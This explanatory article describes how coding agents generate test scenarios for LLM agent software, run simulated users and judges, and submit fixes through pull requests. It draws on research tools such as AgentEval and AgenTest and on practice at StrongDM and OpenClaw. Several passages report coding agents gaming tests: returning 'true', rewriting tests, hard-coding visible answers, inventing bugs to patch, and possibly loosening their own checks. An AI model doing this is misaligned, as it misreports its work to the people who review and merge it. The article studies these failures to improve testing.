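# How coding agents test agent software and open pull requests to fix it

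## What agent software is and how one agent can test another

Agent software is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and calls tools to do it. The term covers the model's prompts, its tools and the code around them. One example is an assistant that looks up an airline booking and cancels it. Another is a coding agent, which reads and edits a program's source code, runs commands and can propose its changes to the program's maintainers. A developer can have the coding agent use the assistant as a customer would, report what breaks, write a repair and submit it for approval.

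### Inside an agent

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes an agent as a loop. The program passes each incoming message to the language model. The model plans, using its memory of the conversation and stored documents, and returns either a reply or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it and returns the result to the model, which then decides on the next step.

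In one test case, a driver writes in to say that his phone number has changed. The agent should make two tool calls, one to fetch his customer record and one to update it with the new number. The driver sees only a sentence or two of text, but he needs the number to change in the database.

The model is one part of an agent's software. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company deploys the model together with prompts, policies, tools and guardrails (rules that block certain inputs or actions), and that a change to any of these can break something that used to work. Rewording one sentence of a prompt is therefore a software change that needs testing like any other.

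### Why ordinary tests cover it poorly

Programmers test software at several levels. A unit test runs one small piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. An integration test checks that several pieces work together. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. Most teams try to have many quick unit tests and few end-to-end ones. All these tests work best when the same input gives the same result every time.

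An agent often responds differently to the same request. Its wording or tool call can change from one run to the next, so a single passing test proves less than it would for other software. Kohl and colleagues deal with this in two ways. First, they check which tool the agent called and with what values, and ignore how it phrased the reply, so the same check works when the customer writes in German or Chinese. Second, they replace the model with a mock, which returns answers the developer wrote in advance, so the rest of the program behaves identically on every run.

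A mock can test whether the surrounding code responds correctly after the model calls a tool, but not whether the real model would have called it. The files in the BMW prototype's coverage report contain 136 statements, and the tests executed all but one. This is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary program, because much of the prototype's behaviour comes from a model that the coverage figure does not count.

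Agents are also hard to test because some faults appear only several turns into a conversation. In Lin and colleagues' airline example, a customer asks to cancel a booking, and the agent lists the bookings and asks which one to cancel and why. After the customer answers, the agent looks up the booking, finds it eligible and asks for confirmation. A tester can't reach this confirmation step with a single opening message.

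An agent's mistakes can also do damage. An agent that cancels a flight booking before the customer has agreed has changed real data, and Lin and colleagues describe such failures as silent and often irreversible. A test of this behaviour needs a disposable copy of the booking system so that it doesn't cancel a real customer's flight. Even an agent that only produces text can cost a company money. Kohl and colleagues recall a Canadian airline that was liable for discounts its chatbot had invented.

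### Repositories, pull requests and merge gates

The rest of the process uses the ordinary machinery of software development, which has its own vocabulary.

- A repository holds all the files of a project together with the history of their changes.
- A commit is one saved set of edits in that history.
- A branch is a separate line of commits, on which someone can work without disturbing the main code.
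- A pull request is a proposal to bring a branch into the main code. Others can read it, comment on it and test it before anyone merges it. Some companies say "merge request".
- Continuous integration (CI) is a service that builds the program and runs its tests automatically whenever someone submits a change.
- A merge gate is the set of conditions that a repository enforces before a merge, usually an approval and a required check, meaning an automated test run that must pass.

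Developers can keep an agent's prompts in the same repository as its code and commit changes to both in the same way. But many agents call a model that another company hosts, and an update to that model can change the agent's behaviour without any commit to the repository. Kohl and colleagues therefore rerun their tests after a model update as well as after a change to prompts, tools or data.

### The loop in six steps

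| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenario | Documentation, earlier conversations or a bug report | A written test case: a starting state, a user's goal and the outcome that counts as correct |
| 2. Simulated use | The scenario and a fresh session of the software under test | A record of the conversation and, where the tester has access, of tool calls and changed data |
| 3. Verdict | The record and the expected outcome | Pass, fail or inconclusive |
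| 4. Fix | The record of a failed run and the repository | Commits on a branch |
| 5. Pull request | The commits and the evidence that they work | A proposal open to review, with CI results attached |
| 6. Merge | The proposal, the reviews and the check results | A new version of the main code, or a refusal |

AgentEval, the testing framework that Lin and colleagues built, carries out the first three steps. It starts by holding conversations with the airline agent, using only the chat window, and works out from them where the agent stops to check something. It then writes tests for those points. One possible test is to answer "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation and see whether it cancels anyway. In each test, a language model called the simulated user plays the customer. It has a goal and may have information that the agent being tested cannot see.

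The oracle is whatever decides whether a run passed. It can be a check on stored data, a rule applied to the event log, a person, or a language model acting as judge. AgentEval uses a judge model that reads only the conversation, so it works on agents whose internals the tester can't access. But if the agent wrongly cancels a booking and never mentions it, the judge has no evidence of the mistake.

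AgentEval does not repair anything. If the airline agent failed the test, a coding agent with access to the repository would use the record of the conversation to look for the cause. The prompt might never state that confirmation must come first, or the cancellation tool might accept unconfirmed requests. The coding agent would then edit the prompt or the tool on a branch and run the same scenario on the old and new code. The fix passes this before/after check only if the old version fails the scenario and the new one passes.

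The pull request then includes the edit and, ideally, the records of both runs. CI runs the project's other tests, since a stricter confirmation rule may well have broken something else. A person or a review agent reads the change. A review agent is an AI agent that comments on pull requests, approves them or blocks them. If the merge gate's conditions hold, the change is merged into the main code, and the scenario can stay in the test collection to catch the same fault if it returns.

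Kohl and colleagues recommend much the same procedure to human developers. A developer who receives a complaint about an agent writes a test that reproduces the complaint, watches it fail, then changes the agent until the test passes. The new part is that a language model does each of these jobs.

### Three situations that look alike

The six steps stay the same whatever the software under test is, but how far anyone can trust the result depends heavily on it.

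When a coding agent works on ordinary software, such as a program whose export button has stopped working, the agent may behave differently from run to run, but the button usually behaves the same way each time. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, uses tasks of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that a model gets a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Those tests are ordinary code, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

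When one agent tests another, the behavior of both can vary. A failed run may be the fault of the software under test, a simulated user that strayed from the task, or a judge model that misread the conversation. AgentEval and the airline agent it tests are separate programs, and AgentEval never sees the airline agent's prompts or code. To find out how many of the reported failures were real, Lin and colleagues had to add an auditor with access to the airline agent's source code.

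When an agent tests and changes the repository that holds its own prompts, tools and surrounding program, merging a change also changes the tester. If the change loosens one of the agent's checks, the next round of testing may use the looser check. If the same model writes the fix, plays the customer, judges the run and reviews the pull request, an error it tends to overlook can pass every stage.

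Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already has some of these overlaps. Claude writes most of the code that the company merges, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and a Claude judge measures how often Claude's coding sessions succeed. Human engineers still direct and review the work.

Not everything an agent does for its maker is self-modification. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold. This work maintained a service and did not necessarily change the coding agent's own prompts or tools. Editing those prompts and tools also does not retrain the underlying model. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point.

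### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and its testing tools are open to inspection. According to AI Engineer's *OpenClaw*, a profile of the project, people reach it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging apps, and it can manage their email and calendars, operate a browser, and work with files and shell commands. It keeps a memory between conversations, and users can extend it with plugins. Almost every difficulty described above applies to it. For example, a conversation may run for days, and a wrong tool call can affect a user's real email.

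Peter Steinberger, an Austria-based programmer, started OpenClaw in 2025 as a weekend project. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman he had "prompted it into existence", so the code included a model's work from the start. Steinberger joined OpenAI in 2026 and still makes the technical decisions. A non-profit foundation now looks after the project, and OpenAI is one of its major donors. OpenClaw welcomes pull requests written with AI help, which Steinberger calls "prompt requests".

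OpenClaw's developers test it with tools that, according to its *QA overview*, cover what unit tests cannot. An artificial message channel imitates direct messages, threads, reactions, edits and deletions. A companion tool feeds messages in, displays the transcript and exports a report. The repository contains the basic test scenarios. For bugs that appear only on a real messaging service or screen, a tool named Mantis compares behaviour before and after a change and gathers evidence for the pull request.

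OpenClaw can edit files and run commands, so it fits two of the situations above. A separate coding agent may test and repair it, or a developer may have an OpenClaw assistant work on OpenClaw's own source.

### How much code agents write

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, by its own count, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's later stock-market filing says Claude made more than 90% of code "contributions" in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing never defines a contribution and acknowledges that no outside party has verified several of Anthropic's internal metrics. The two percentages may well measure different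 things, so they don't reliably show a ten-point rise in four months.

GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, has broader data and also does its own counting. In its yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rises from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September. That is about 110 million pull requests in one month, according to @IT's Japanese summary of the report, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*.

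Established companies seem to have moved more slowly, at least up to March 2026. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard examined work records from more than 700 software companies. By that month, 95% of the companies had introduced coding agents, but agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The records come from a platform that tracks developers' work, so they are a useful check on what AI companies publish about themselves.

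None of these numbers is a count of autonomous pull requests alone, meaning those an agent opens without a person having decided on that particular change. GitHub's total, for example, also includes pull requests where a developer asked an agent to fix a specific bug, read the result and merged it.

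## How test scenarios are generated

When a coding agent writes its own test scenarios, the hard part is specifying the correct outcome. A language model can generate an almost unlimited number of plausible customer requests, but a request tests very little unless the scenario also correctly states how the software should handle it.

### Where an agent can start

Written business rules are the most direct starting point for test scenarios, because a rule such as "refunds up to 30 days after delivery" already specifies the correct outcome. However, they don't cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

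If there are no rules to read, an agent can talk to the software and map the steps that conversations pass through. The map shows where a conversation could go wrong, but it records what the software does, which may differ from what it should do.

A coding agent can also base scenarios on the latest change, which suits pull requests. If a commit edits the refund tool, the coding agent reads the changed lines and writes scenarios about refunds. This keeps the test run short but misses effects on other behavior, such as when a new sentence about refunds changes how the tested agent handles exchanges.

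Test scenarios can come from bug reports, which describe failures that have supposedly already happened. Chauhan (2026), in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory*, recommends using the report to reproduce the bug before changing any code, and stopping if the bug doesn't appear. He warns that current models, when told to fix a bug, may invent one and patch it. Bug reports also overrepresent faults that annoy customers, since a customer who benefits from a fault, such as by getting a refund on day 31 under a 30-day policy, is unlikely to complain.

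Finally, a developer can tell the agent to use the software and report anything odd. This can reveal faults that no rule covers, but the agent must decide what counts as a fault.

### A worked example: the 30-day refund

Suppose a support agent may refund orders up to 30 days after delivery. The tester tries refund requests on days 29, 30 and 31, because mistakes about limits show up near the limit. If a developer wrote "fewer than 30 days" in the refund tool, it would wrongly refuse a request on day 30, but tests on day 10 or day 60 would still pass.

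The simulated user then approaches each order with one of four strategies:

- ask plainly, giving the order number
- give a delivery date three days later than the real one
- plead a hardship, such as a stay in hospital
- ask for a change of address first, and for the refund afterwards

Three days and four strategies make 12 scenarios. Running each three times gives 36 runs, of which 24 should end in a refund and 12 in a refusal. Here is the scenario for day 31 with the wrong date:

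| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may refund an order up to and including the 30th calendar day after delivery |
| Clock | Noon on 1 October 2026, in the shop's time zone |
| Stored data | Order 4471 belongs to Dana Reyes; price $60, status "delivered", delivery date 31 August, no earlier refund |
| User's goal | Get the $60 back |
| What the user knows | Her name, her email address and the order number; she believes that the parcel came on 3 September |
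| User's strategy | Mention 3 September in the first message; confirm if the agent asks for confirmation; after a refusal, ask once more and then stop |
| Limit | Ten messages from the user |
| Correct outcome | The agent makes no refund call, the order record stays as it was, and the agent tells Dana that the refund period has ended |

The support agent sees only Dana's messages and whatever it looks up. To write the scenario, the coding agent also has to settle points that the rule leaves open, such as whether day 30 counts and which time zone determines when it ends. If it can't find the answer in the documentation, it should ask a person, because a guess would become the test's definition of correct behaviour.

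Three repeats can easily miss an occasional fault. If the support agent wrongly refunds Dana in one run out of five, the chance that all three runs miss it is 0.8³, or about 51%. It takes 11 repeats to bring that below 10%. The 36 runs will find frequent faults, but a tester worried about rare ones should probably add repeats on day 31, where a mistake costs the shop money.

### From business rules to tests: AgenTest

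*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automatically generates test scenarios from rules. The researchers tried it on simulated customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, all from the public benchmark τ²-bench.

AgenTest first uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions given before every conversation) and the definitions of its tools. AgenTest tracks which passages of the prompt have produced a rule and has the model reread the rest. The model then adds rules from its general knowledge of how businesses work, because the prompt and tool definitions can leave rules out. In one example, Alice asks the airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. Neither the prompt nor the tool definition says that the person asking must own the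 reservation.

A filter removes duplicates and any inferred rule that relies on something the agent's data can't represent. For example, it removes a rule that passengers must be "eligible to travel" because the airline's database doesn't represent eligibility.

Next, AgenTest splits each rule into specifications with three parts: Given (the precondition), When (the request) and Then (the expected result). The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class or if the customer's insurance covers the reason. Each of these conditions gives one specification in which the agent may cancel. A cancellation is forbidden only when all four conditions fail, so negating one at a time would be a mistake. A customer without insurance, for example, may still hold a business ticket. The insurance condition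 can fail in two ways, which gives two more specifications: one where the customer has no insurance and one where the insurance doesn't cover the reason.

AgenTest then searches the test database for a record that satisfies the precondition. For example, it translates "the order has been delivered" into a query (table orders, field status, equals, delivered). If no record matches, it alters one to match, and if that fails, it skips the specification. Before running the test, AgenTest also replays the tool calls that a correct agent would make, to check that correct behaviour is possible.

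The simulated user gets one of 67 strategies. Quan and colleagues built these around kinds of rules, so they don't mention airlines or phones. For an eligibility rule, the user narrowly fails a condition. For a rule about confirmation, the user agrees before the agent has listed the details. AgenTest first favours strategies for violations that the tester could observe and that the tools don't already block. After each round, it moves strategies that exposed a bug up the order and moves those that repeatedly failed down. Testing stops when AgenTest reaches its limit on runs or has tried every pairing of specification and strategy.

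In the evaluation, mining yielded 483 rules, filtering left 369, and splitting turned those into 551 specifications. AgenTest could build a test for 504 of them. Each test ran once with a plain, cooperative user and twice with users who followed strategies, for a total of 1,512 runs per underlying model. The same agents ran on two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Two of the paper's authors read every AgenTest run and every violation that a competing tool reported, and counted each broken specification once.

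| Approach | How it makes tests | Bugs, DeepSeek | Bugs, Qwen | Alarms confirmed, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 278 tasks written by hand | 5 | 8 | 25.0% |
| IntellAgent | Samples combinations of policies | 20 | 41 | 46.5% |
| MANTRA | Builds tasks and fixed checks from policy and tools | 6 | 12 | 5.7% |
| AgenTest | One specification at a time | 89 | 121 | 82.6% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward AgenTest. It counts bugs using AgenTest's own specification, IntellAgent can't run on the telecom agent, and MANTRA sends a single message without simulating a user. But on the airline and shop agents alone, AgenTest found 64 and 89 bugs, compared with IntellAgent's 20 and 41. IntellAgent was slightly ahead only at very small budgets, below 44 runs on one model and 178 on the other.

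Most of the gain came from the strategies. On the DeepSeek model, the plain user exposed 6 bugs in 504 runs, while the full procedure exposed 89 in 1,512. Learning from earlier outcomes mattered much less. Choosing strategies at random exposed 84 bugs, and the difference of five could well be luck.

The plain round also had a higher rate of false alarms than the strategy rounds. Of the 195 violations that AgenTest reported on DeepSeek, 34 were wrong. The strategy rounds accounted for 15 wrong reports out of 157, which leaves 19 out of 38 in the plain round. If a coding agent had tried to fix every violation from the plain round, half of its fixes would have targeted behaviour that was already correct.

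On DeepSeek, 45 of the 89 bugs broke rules that appear in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions, as did 44 of the 121 on Qwen. A tester that relied only on written rules would have had no reason to look for these bugs. The model has to infer unwritten rules from its general knowledge, which is the least reliable source of specifications. Reviewers judged 80.6% of the inferred specifications correct, compared with 91.2% of those from the prompt and all of those from tool definitions.

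### From a map of the conversation to tests: AgentEval

AgentEval, by Lin and colleagues, uses only the chat window. It has no rules to extract, so it first builds a map of the agent's behaviour. For most agents this takes 12 conversations of up to six turns each. In the first, the tester asks what the agent can do. In the next two, it completes an ordinary task, and in the fourth it repeats an earlier request to check whether the answer stays the same. For the other eight, a planning model reads the earlier conversations and picks behaviour they have barely covered.

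A language model then labels every turn. "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label because both ask for the same information. AgentEval draws an arrow from one label to another whenever the second directly follows the first, and records what the user did in between. One of the resulting maps of the airline agent has 46 labels and 54 arrows.

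To write boundary tests, AgentEval cycles through the steps on the map and has a model disturb the conversation at each one, for example by leaving out a prerequisite or giving an ambiguous value. If a step comes late in a conversation, the test first replays the turns that lead to it. AgentEval makes up to 50 boundary tests per agent, plus up to 50 functional tests that repeat conversations that went well during exploration. Generating each kind takes less than two hours, including exploration.

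The boundary tests found serious faults. In one, a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking, and the agent cancelled it without asking for confirmation. The customer withdrew the request in the next turn. In another, the shop's agent refused to act on another customer's order but then revealed that customer's user ID, city and ZIP code.

Such finds were rare. Lin and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times on four agents. The auditor, a language model with access to the source code, classified 81 failed boundary runs as real faults, and human reviewers confirmed 43 of them. For functional tests, reviewers confirmed 43 of 69. The reported false-alarm rates of 3 to 7% for boundary tests come from the same auditor, so the true rates are probably higher.

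### Random variation: Neo

Wang, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) take a looser approach in *Neo*, which they tried on an eBay chatbot that answers sellers' questions about their money. Neo plans one message at a time. For each, it randomly chooses whether to follow up, repeat or change the subject, the message's intent (from routine to malicious), and how angry or pleased the user sounds. Developers set the probabilities, which then shift depending on whether the chatbot handled the last message well. With a follow-up probability of 0.2, a session jumps between topics, while at 0.7 it explores one in depth.

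In a security test, six people wrote 120 malicious questions in about five hours, and seven of the questions broke the chatbot. Neo wrote 120 in half an hour, and four of those broke it. With so few failures, it's hard to say whether Neo or the people wrote more effective questions. Neo's messages were less natural, though. In a second experiment, about 32% of its multi-turn sessions contained an abrupt or unnatural follow-up.

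### How generated scenarios go wrong

Suppose again that the refund tool mistakenly checks for "fewer than 30 days". A coding agent that reads the code to learn what should happen will write a scenario that expects a refusal on day 30. That scenario will pass while the bug exists and fail once somebody fixes it. AgentEval's functional tests carry the same risk because their expected values come from what the agent said during exploration. In one run, the shop's agent quoted a price difference of $7.01 when the correct figure was $8.01. If it had made that error during exploration, the test's expected value would have been $7.01.

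Agents that write tests from a written specification avoid copying the code's mistakes, but they also misread specifications. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four coding agents on writing checks from plain-language descriptions across 291 tasks. The agents missed a violation on 18 to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27%. The best agent avoided both errors on only 63% of the tasks.

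In AgenTest, 66 of the 551 specifications were wrong. Of these, 30 had no support in their source, 17 dropped a condition, and 19 contradicted the prompt or the tool documentation. One forbade duplicate items in an exchange, although the tool's documentation explicitly allows them. In an automatic repair loop, an error like this is worse than a missed bug because the coding agent would change working software.

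Other scenarios are impossible in the test environment. AgenTest dropped 21 specifications because the environment can't represent the state they need, such as a phone line that has moved to another carrier. AgentEval's auditor rejected banking tests that assumed records missing from the database. Checks like AgenTest's replay of the correct tool calls catch many of these scenarios with little effort.

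Generated test sets also concentrate on easy cases. Of the 280 IntellAgent conversations with a confirmed violation on the Qwen model, 169 broke the same rule, which forbids the agent from stating facts that no user or tool supplied. Each of those conversations cost as much to run as a test of something new. Targeting one rule at a time spreads the tests more evenly, but Quan and colleagues still missed 20 bugs on one model and 25 on the other that rival tools found, mostly in long conversations with several goals. That is why the refund example includes a change of address.

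The available measures of how thorough a set of scenarios is are weak. One is the number of possible sessions. Neo can in principle produce n! × (|I| × |T|)ⁿ different sessions of n turns, where |I| is the number of intents and |T| the number of tones. With four intents, 21 tones and five turns, that is about 500 billion, but nearly all of these sessions differ only in ways that don't affect whether a bug appears. Even coverage of attack categories is also a weak measure. Neo spread its 120 malicious questions evenly over five categories, and every failure came from the 24 questions in a single category that mixed several attacks. The human testers put 33 questions into that category, which may explain most of their lead over Neo.

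Counting distinct boundaries is better, yet AgentEval's own comparison shows how loosely that count tracks faults. Lin and colleagues also generated boundary tests from randomly chosen turns of the earlier conversations:

| Agent | Distinct boundaries, random turns | Distinct boundaries, AgentEval | Confirmed faults, random turns | Confirmed faults, AgentEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31.2 | 46.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
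| Shop | 31.6 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Telecom | 28.0 | 38.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Banking | 36.2 | 42.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

These are averages per repetition, and the fault counts vary so much between repetitions that most of the differences may be noise. AgentEval covered more boundaries on all four agents but confirmed slightly fewer faults on two of them.

Planting faults and counting how many the scenarios catch is a more direct measure. AgentEval's tests caught on average 28 of 32 faults planted in the agents' policies and 17 of 29 planted in their tools. However, Lin and colleagues planted each fault in a rule or tool that an existing test used. The results therefore show how well the tests catch faults in the rules and tools they cover, but not how many faults lie outside that coverage.

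### Held-out scenarios

Even a good scenario is less useful once the coding agent can read it, because the agent can write code that passes that one case without getting the general behaviour right. Suppose the agent sees only Dana's scenario from day 31. It could pass the test by cutting the refund period to 27 days, so that even the delivery date Dana gives would fall outside it. Scenarios for days 29 and 30 that the agent has never seen would expose this. Machine-learning researchers call data held back this way a holdout set.

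*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a "software factory" at StrongDM, a company that makes access-management software, in which people neither write nor review code. The team found that agents took shortcuts with ordinary tests, for example by writing a function that always returns "true". Agents can also rewrite tests stored with the code to match whatever the code does. The team therefore switched to scenarios written as user stories, often stored outside the codebase, and used a language model to judge the results. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective.

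StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes running scenarios against imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google services, which lets the company run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching the real services' limits. According to Willison, coding agents built the imitations largely from public documentation. The method could be expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, and Willison says the method would interest him far less at $20,000 a month.

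StrongDM measures success as "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. This suits software that behaves differently each time, but an average can hide a consistent fault. If the refund agent gives in to the hardship plea on day 31 in all three repeats and gets everything else right, its satisfaction is 33 out of 36, or 92%, even though the shop would be refunding every late customer who pleads hardship.

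According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the loop runs until the held-out scenarios pass. The coding agent learns something about these scenarios from each failure it receives, so after enough rounds they no longer work as a holdout. A team that wants an unbiased final score needs another set whose results never feed back into the work.

McCarthy gives no figures on whether held-out scenarios lead to better software. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It had coding agents build, extend or tune other agents while seeing only some of the test cases. In eleven attempts to build an agent from scratch, the coding agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In one of the eleven, it had written the answers to its two visible cases into the code.

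That gap overstates the problem a little, because the hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the visible ones left out. The tuning tasks give a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The tuned agents gained 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones, so a developer who looked only at the visible score would have thought the improvement was about seven times as large as it was. This shows that held-out cases reveal false progress, but not that using them makes the finished software better.

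A bug fix can pass one set of tests and fail another even if the agent did not game the first set. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran machine-written tests on machine-written bug fixes that nobody had yet refined against those tests. Of the 229 fixes that passed, 50 failed the project's hidden or older tests. Some of those 50 may have passed only because the machine-written tests were weak.

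Hiding all tests from coding agents also has a drawback, because it can lower their scores. On two of the *AgentSWE* building tasks, agents scored 0.0 and 4.2 with no visible cases, and about 34 on both with two. Two more cases did not raise scores further, though the figures are rough because each setting had only three attempts. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that leaving tests of existing behaviour visible in the repository raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for two models. The tests protected old features from damage and revealed names and conventions that later tasks relied on.

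A sensible split for the refund agent would be to show the coding agent the failed run with Dana and the tests of everything that already works, and to withhold the other days and strategies.

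## How simulated users hold a conversation, and how far they resemble people

A scenario describes what a customer wants and knows, but it can't script most of what she says, because that depends on how the agent replies. A language model has to write her messages while the test runs. If the model departs from the scenario, the run may test nothing. If it follows the scenario but behaves unlike a customer, the agent may pass and still struggle with real people.

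### The brief

The model playing the customer works from a brief that the agent never sees. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how well models follow the briefs in the τ-bench family of customer-service tests. Each brief contains a persona, a goal, the facts the customer knows and those she doesn't, and instructions for that task. General guidelines for all tasks require the model to reveal information only when the agent asks for it, to invent nothing, and to continue until it has reached the goal. In some tests, the simulated user also has tools. A telecom customer, for example, can switch her phone's airplane mode on or off.

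Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* documents a simpler format with two parts. The starting prompt is the customer's first message, word for word. The conversation plan is a hidden instruction that describes the customer's goals and how to react if the agent asks certain questions. For a customer returning a kettle, the starting prompt might be "I'd like to send something back". The plan might be that she wants a refund to her card, gives the order number only if asked, and accepts store credit after two refusals.

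A model can write both parts from the agent's instructions and tool definitions, and the developer can then edit the result. The simulator runs each case against a fixed version of the agent and saves the messages and tool calls. It stops after five turns unless the developer changes the limit. The limit keeps the two models from talking forever, but a customer with two requests may well need more than five turns.

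### How the model writes each message

Most simulators are stateless, meaning that they keep no separate record of progress. For every message, the model rereads the brief and the conversation so far and writes the next message in a single step. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, express this as

uₜ ~ π(uₜ | G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where G is the user's goal, Hₜ₋₁ the earlier conversation, aₜ the agent's latest message, and uₜ the reply that the model π generates. In that one step, the model has to work out which requests the agent has already handled, what it may reveal now and whether to stop. In long conversations, it tends to lose track.

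A stateful simulator first updates a record of progress, Sₜ, and then writes the message with that record in view:

Sₜ = Φ(Sₜ₋₁, G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ), then uₜ ~ π(uₜ | Sₜ, G, Hₜ₋₁, aₜ)

In ARGUS, the record is a stack of tasks with the current one on top. At each turn, the model can add a task, remove the top one, change one or leave the stack unchanged. Suppose a customer wants a new delivery address and then a refund. The address change starts on top, with the refund below it. When the agent asks for the order number, the model puts "give the order number" on top, writes the reply, and removes that task once the agent has the number. The refund stays in the stack, so the simulator is less likely to omit it.

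### How a simulated user spoils a test

Suppose a shop's support agent must ask for a customer's email address before opening the order, but someone has accidentally deleted that rule from its prompt. In the scenario that covers this rule, a simulated customer named Marta wants to know when order 5120 will arrive. Her brief says to withhold her email address until the agent asks for it. If the simulator follows the brief, Marta gives only the order number. The faulty agent then gives her the delivery date without asking for the address, and the run correctly fails.

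Instead, the simulator opens with "Hi, I'm Marta Silva, order 5120", adds her email address and asks when the parcel will come. The agent opens the order and tells her. The record contains an email address followed by an order lookup, as it could with a working agent, so the agent passes the test. The shop then releases an agent that will discuss an order with anyone who knows its number.

A test can just as easily fail an agent that works. If the simulator writes order number 5210 instead of 5120, the agent finds no such order and can't give a date. The test is marked as a failure, and a coding agent may then try to fix a lookup tool that already works.

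Jain and Sandhu saw the first mistake in a run that passed. The simulated telecom customer gave its name and phone number in its opening message, before the agent had asked for either.

### What happens when people play the customer

The most direct way to judge a simulator is to give people the same task. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users. Both groups asked an AI assistant for help planning a trip, planning meals, choosing a gift or learning a skill.

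| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Average tokens (word fragments) per user message | 37 | 178 |
| Conversations with a polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Conversations where the user promises to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

The people talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to OpenAI's GPT models, so the assistants may explain part of the gap. But the choice of assistant is very unlikely to explain such large differences in politeness or promises. A bigger limitation for software testing is that planning a trip has no single correct outcome, so the study can show that simulated users sound different from people but not that they would change a test's result.

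Two studies from 2026 measured pass-or-fail verdicts on τ-bench, where a run passes if the database ends in the expected state and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks. The agent's overall success rates were fairly close, at 45.2% with Americans and 50% with simulated users, but the differences were larger on some tasks and went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39%.

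Across six levels of difficulty, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. The method probably inflates this figure, because the researchers sorted tasks into levels by their results in five simulated runs, with only three tasks per level. A task that failed in all five runs could only have the same or better results in later runs, even with another simulated user.

The gap also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and simulated users predicted the second group's results much less accurately. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%.

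*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Newer, stronger models were not reliably closer to people.

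One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When it later asked which order he meant, he typed "I am not sure". GPT-4o, as the simulated user, answered in full sentences, told the agent straight away that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The person took eight turns, so Google's default limit would have ended the conversation before he finished.

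The participants in both studies were playing a role and had no money of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to remove conversations in which people played the role badly. Real customers are probably messier than this sample, so the true gap could be larger.

### Errors that hide defects

A cooperative simulated customer can hide an agent's faults by doing part of its job. If she volunteers every detail, the test can't show whether the agent would remember to ask. If she writes in complete sentences, it can't show whether the agent understands fragments. If she calmly tries another route whenever the agent gets stuck, it may never show how the agent handles someone who just repeats "wrong reservation", as one of the participants did.

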